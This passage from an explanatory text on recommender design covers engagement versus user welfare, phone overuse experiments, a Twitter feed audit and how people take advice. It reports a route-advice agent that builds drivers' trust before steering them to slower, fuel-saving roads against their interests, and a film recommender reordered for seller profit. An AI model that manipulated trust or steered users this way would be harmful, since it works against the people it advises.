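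Suppose a prediction that is one star too high raises a user's rating by 0.3 stars. If the system bases its next prediction on that rating, the new prediction will be 0.3 stars too high, and the one after that 0.09, so the effect of a single mistake fades. But if a shop adds half a star to its own products' predicted ratings every time it displays them, the displayed ratings settle about 0.71 stars too high, because each group of customers passes on part of the earlier inflation. A designer can measure how much predictions influence ratings by hiding them from a random sample of users and comparing those users' ratings with everyone else's.

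In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, a later study by the same team, randomly assigned recommendations changed the prices people said they would pay for digital songs, even after the researchers controlled for participants' tastes. This fits the wider evidence that relevant anchors affect what people will pay.

### A quick self and a reflective self

Clicks can mislead a system even when nothing on the screen acts as an anchor. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away.

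Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self visits for a purpose and wants to leave once it has had enough. The quick self reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self has a say. This differs from the beta-delta formula, in which one chooser gives extra weight to the present. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
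- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the quick self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item is worth v − W more than doing something else. In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as items keep hooking the quick self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W in lost time. The value of the visit, S, and its length, T, are therefore

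S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and visits only if S is not negative. The table uses v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user always wants five items.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 | none, as the user quits | would be −1.5 |

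The platform observes only the length of visits. As it makes its content more moreish, visits grow from 5 items to 14 while their value to the user falls from 10 to 1. Slightly past that point, the user, by then one of the platform's most engaged, stops coming, with no warning to the platform.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If better content raised q to 0.89 and p stayed at zero, visits would also grow to nine items, but each visit would be worth 18, compared with 6 when p = 0.8. Visit length alone would not distinguish the two cases.

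Content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too. Suppose the average value of an item is 3 + p, where p measures how strongly the content hooks users. A visit is worth most to the user, about 11.5, when p is 0.55 and the user sees about six items. Visits are longest, at nearly 20 items, when p is 0.94, but they are then worth nothing to the user. Engagement is a good guide to user value until p reaches 0.55 and a bad one beyond it. A platform that keeps tuning for longer visits ends up leaving the user indifferent between coming and staying away, much as the best inspection rule for a perfectly rational buyer leaves the buyer indifferent.

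Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen even when users choose rationally. For example, someone who needs to fix a tap may sit through five slow videos when one good one would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's welfare.

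The model makes platforms look better by assuming that users know how long they will stay. At p = 0.92, someone who doesn't foresee the unwanted items would keep visiting and lose 1.5 each time.

### Overuse in the field

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured how much people use their phones against their own wishes. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

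In one experiment, a random group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not lift a limit at once. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

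A second random treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps during a three-week period. They cut 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes less a day than the control group, and over the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. Use is therefore partly a habit, so an impulsive hour today leads to more use later. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total.

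The 22 minutes was measured directly, while the 48 depends on assumptions about demand and how quickly habits fade. The surveys also helped participants set limits that matched their stated ideal, so a limit buried in a settings menu would probably have less effect. Demand for commitment can also come from confusion, as with the gym contracts, but these participants kept their limits for twelve weeks, and those who used the limits more also reported more trouble controlling their use. This is better evidence of real demand than signing a contract once.

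*Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It also estimates that overuse causes a welfare loss of about $20 billion a year for American users, while a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to them. Most users therefore seem to be in the middle rows of the table, where visits are too long but still worthwhile. The data predate the growth of short-video feeds, which may have changed this.

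### Feeds ranked by clicks and by answers

Milli and colleagues tested the revealed-preference assumption in an audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the engagement algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

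Participants liked the engagement algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological feed overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political posts less (by 0.18). The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, so time spent was a reasonable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

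These results compare posts that the algorithm selected, so they don't establish that hostility itself holds people's attention. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A browser extension randomly hid toxic posts from some users, and people who saw less toxic content engaged less.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from participants' answers, keeping the ten posts each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it left out posts from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Asking people what they want may give them a more one-sided feed.

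The study is limited because its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and because reading twenty posts for a survey is unlike scrolling. The algorithm had also chosen about half of the posts in the pool, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to pick. And because the study was a snapshot, it could not show how people change what they write once they learn what the algorithm rewards. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model part of this feedback loop between the ranking and users' behaviour.

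### Advice on the same journey every day

An adviser who meets the same person repeatedly has to consider how today's advice affects whether the person listens tomorrow. *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions* (Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2012) reports the most direct test of this, with 375 people recruited online.

In each of 25 rounds, participants chose one of four roads to work. Before each choice, a software agent that knew the travel time and fuel use of every road recommended one. Participants earned more for faster journeys, while the researchers scored the agent on how little fuel the driver used. Participants knew that the agent's goal differed from theirs, and they learned the travel time only for the road they took.

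The researchers first needed to predict how drivers respond to advice. Their user model treats "follow the advice" as a fifth option alongside the four roads. The driver remembers how each option has turned out and chooses among them by the logit rule. The most successful version applies the shape of hyperbolic discounting to the past. It weights an experience from t rounds ago in proportion to 1/t, so yesterday's journey counts ten times as much as one from ten days ago. This version fitted data from 90 people better than a plain average, a memory of the last seven journeys, or weights that fade by a constant factor.

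The agent recommends the road with the lowest value of

(1 − w) × travel time + w × fuel

after dividing each quantity by its average. The weight w sets how selfish the agent is. To choose it, the researchers simulated 10,000 drivers for every w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that used the least fuel. With the hyperbolic model, the best w was 0.58. They also built a second agent from a more rational user model, in which drivers mostly pick whichever option has the best record and occasionally try another. Its best w was 0.29.

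*Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, a longer paper by Azaria, Gal and colleagues, added an agent that approximates the optimal policy. The agent estimates how each recommendation would affect fuel use in later rounds.

| Adviser | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Always the fastest road | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
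| Always the least fuel | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |
| Weighted, more rational user model | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Approximately optimal policy | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |
| Weighted, hyperbolic user model | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |

Drivers used 18% less fuel with advice from the agent with the hyperbolic model than without advice. The agent achieved this partly by building drivers' trust before recommending slower roads that used less fuel. In one case, a driver accepted its recommendation of an 18-minute road that used 4.19 litres, and in the next round accepted a 31-minute road that used 1.6 litres.

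The two weighted agents differ only in their user model, so the gap of 0.68 litres, or 12%, between them is due to the better forecast. On new roads with new people, the gap shrank to 5% in one setting and under 3% in another. The poorer result of the approximately optimal policy is less informative, because that policy was a rough approximation that assumed random advice in all later rounds.

Drivers advised by the agent with the more accurate model took an average of 64.8 minutes per journey, about the same as without advice. The agent with the less accurate model cut the average journey by more than seven minutes and still reduced fuel use by 7%.

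Azaria and colleagues ran a second experiment on a problem small enough to solve in full. Over 25 rounds, 272 people set the power of a car's climate control from 1 to 10, with recommendations from an agent scored only on saving energy. If the agent and the driver both reasoned perfectly, the agent would always recommend 1, and the driver would ignore it and choose the level that suited them best.

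| Adviser | Average power level | Driver's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.20 | 12.29 |
| Always recommends 1 | 4.44 | 11.26 |
| Full planning | 4.36 | 11.65 |
| Weighted, hyperbolic user model | 3.95 | 11.02 |

The recommendation of 1 should not have affected people's choices. They followed it exactly only 19.5% of the time, but they lowered the power by 15% on average, which lost them points. Anchoring on the recommended number would produce this pattern, although some drivers may have hoped the agent knew something useful.

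The planning agent took about twelve hours to compute its policy, and the researchers had to simplify its user model to make that possible. The weighted agent used a cruder plan with a more accurate user model and did better. Azaria and colleagues suggest that exact planning relies too heavily on a forecast that is never exact. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the planning method and the user model, so it can't separate their effects.

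### Recommending for profit

Many recommenders serve a business that prefers some choices to others. In *Movie Recommender System for Profit Maximization*, Azaria, Hassidim and colleagues reordered an existing film recommender's list to suit the seller. Across their experiments, 215 people chose twelve favourite films and then received ten recommendations.

In one setting, each film had a hidden promotion value between 0.1 and 1, which the seller earned if the person said yes to watching it. The chance of a yes fell very slowly with the film's rank on the original list, and was about 0.70 − 0.0017 × rank. The 91st film still had an estimated 54% chance, so with a promotion value of 1 it was worth more to the seller than the top film with a value of 0.7. Reordering the list by expected promotion value raised the seller's average from 0.436 to 0.684 per film, or 57%.

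In the other setting, films cost between $0.99 and $8.99. For a mid-ranked film, the fitted model predicts average revenue of about $0.81 at the lowest price, $1.61 at $4.99 and $1.25 at the highest. The reordered list favoured mid-priced films and earned $1.71 per film, compared with $1.33 for the original list.

Azaria and colleagues report no significant drop in satisfaction, but they also warn users to beware. Their result is only weak evidence that satisfaction held up. In the first setting, people rated the original list 4.13 out of 5 and the reordered one 3.83. With about thirty people in each group, the study would probably have missed any drop smaller than about 0.7 points. The choices were also hypothetical, and each person saw only one list, so the study could not detect a loss of trust over time.

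### Following advice too little and too much

The route experiment also measured how well people use advice that is in their interest. One of the four roads took 52 minutes on average, so a driver who took it every day would have beaten the average in every group. Drivers without advice averaged 64 minutes, little better than the 68 they would have averaged by choosing at random. Drivers whose adviser always named the fastest road followed it less than two thirds of the time and averaged 56.6 minutes. If they had always followed it, they would have averaged 52 minutes at most. Some early distrust was reasonable, since participants knew the adviser had another goal, but they had 25 rounds to see that the advice was good.

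Psychologists have long found that people who already have an opinion give too little weight to advice, often moving only about 30% of the way towards it. How much accuracy they lose depends on how good the adviser is. If the person's errors and the adviser's are independent and equally large, averaging the two opinions cuts the variance of the error by 50%, and moving 30% of the way cuts it by 42%. But if the adviser's errors are a third as large, the best weight on the advice is 90%, which cuts the variance by 90%, while moving 30% of the way cuts it only by half. The better AI advisers become, the more accuracy people lose by discounting their advice.

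Experiments with language models find that people sometimes trust the advice too little and sometimes too much. In a 2025 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted those models did so in fewer than 35%, no more often than people who used their usual sources. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not take up a correct suggestion. In the same year, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. Newer models have surpassed those used in both studies, but the difficulty in the medical study lay largely in how people and models communicated, which a more knowledgeable model would not automatically fix.

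People tend to anchor on advice they see before forming a view, and to stick to a view they have already formed. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing an AI system's reading agreed with it less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. Asking for a first opinion therefore makes people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. It makes sense where the system is often wrong or makes errors a person would catch.

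### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask people what they want, but few users answer surveys, so platforms have far less of this data than they have clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to learn when to trust engagement data. In their model, if the quick self tends to stay longer than the reflective self remains interested (p above q), satisfaction eventually falls as visits get longer. If a platform finds that satisfaction rises and then falls with visit length, its content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. If people meant to see five items and saw nine, the model implies that p is 0.8.

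Minimising regret would be a poor target, though, because a user who never visits has no regret. When moreish content is also more enjoyable, the best visit includes about one item that the user did not plan to see.

A second approach is to infer reflective preferences from behaviour. One method that Milli and colleagues describe uses passive signals, such as time spent, only as far as they predict what users say they value. Another, by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues, uses whether people come back, on the theory that returning is a more deliberate choice than continuing to scroll. But habit also brings people back. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people paid to cut their use were still using the apps less six weeks after the payments ended, so part of what looks like a deliberate return is an effect of earlier use. More than 70% of participants also said they often or always checked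 their phones on waking, which is more habit than deliberate choice.

Commitment tools let users restrict themselves without changing the ranking. Breaks in a feed are a mild version. In the model, a visit to the feed with p = 0.9 lasts 14 items and is worth 1. Replacing a tenth of the items with breaks, which neither hook the user nor satisfy their interest, shortens visits to about 10 items and raises their value to 5.2. The same breaks in a feed with no moreish content lower the value of a visit from 10 to 9.4. Breaks therefore help heavy users much more than they harm others.

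Time limits do even less harm to people who don't need them, because those people don't have to set any. But the limits depend on self-knowledge, and participants in the phone experiment underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use. A platform that earns money from attention also has little reason to make limits easy to find or hard to override.

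A fitted user model improves a system's forecasts but does not change what the system uses them for. Raising w made the route agent more selfish, and a more accurate model of drivers let it use a higher w. An operator that wants users to benefit has to include their outcomes in the system's objective. Azaria and colleagues point out that an agent expecting a longer relationship with a driver would choose a lower w anyway, since it would lose more if the driver stopped following its advice.

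### Whose tastes?

A designer who overrides what people do may be imposing tastes on them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's wishes are the person's actual preferences. But somebody who spends an evening on cat videos and tells a survey that they would rather watch documentaries may be describing the person they think they ought to be. Designers' ideas of what is good for users can also be wrong. Most film recommenders avoid suggesting films that the user has already seen, on the assumption that people want something new. In Azaria and colleagues' film study, people were more willing to watch films they had seen before, by a margin of 37 to 44 percentage points when price was not a factor.

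The reply to this objection is that ranking by engagement also imposes a judgement about what counts. Twitter chose to count two minutes on a post in its favour and to ignore whether the user felt worse afterwards. Since every ranking rests on such decisions, the user's considered judgement is a better basis for them than the designer's taste or whatever is easiest to record. This argument supports tools that people choose for themselves, such as optional limits on phone use. A cap for everyone would have restricted the roughly 42% of participants in the phone experiment who did not want to change how much they used their phones.

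The reply gives less support to designers who want to change a feed for the good of society. People's stated wishes led to more one-sided political feeds, and a designer who corrects for that is no longer just following the user. Milli and colleagues tried a compromise that favoured posts without hostility towards the other side when a participant had rated several posts equally. The revised feed had far less hostile content and was no more one-sided, and participants rated its posts just as highly. The compromise worked partly because the ratings had only three levels, "yes", "indifferent" and "no", which left many ties to break.
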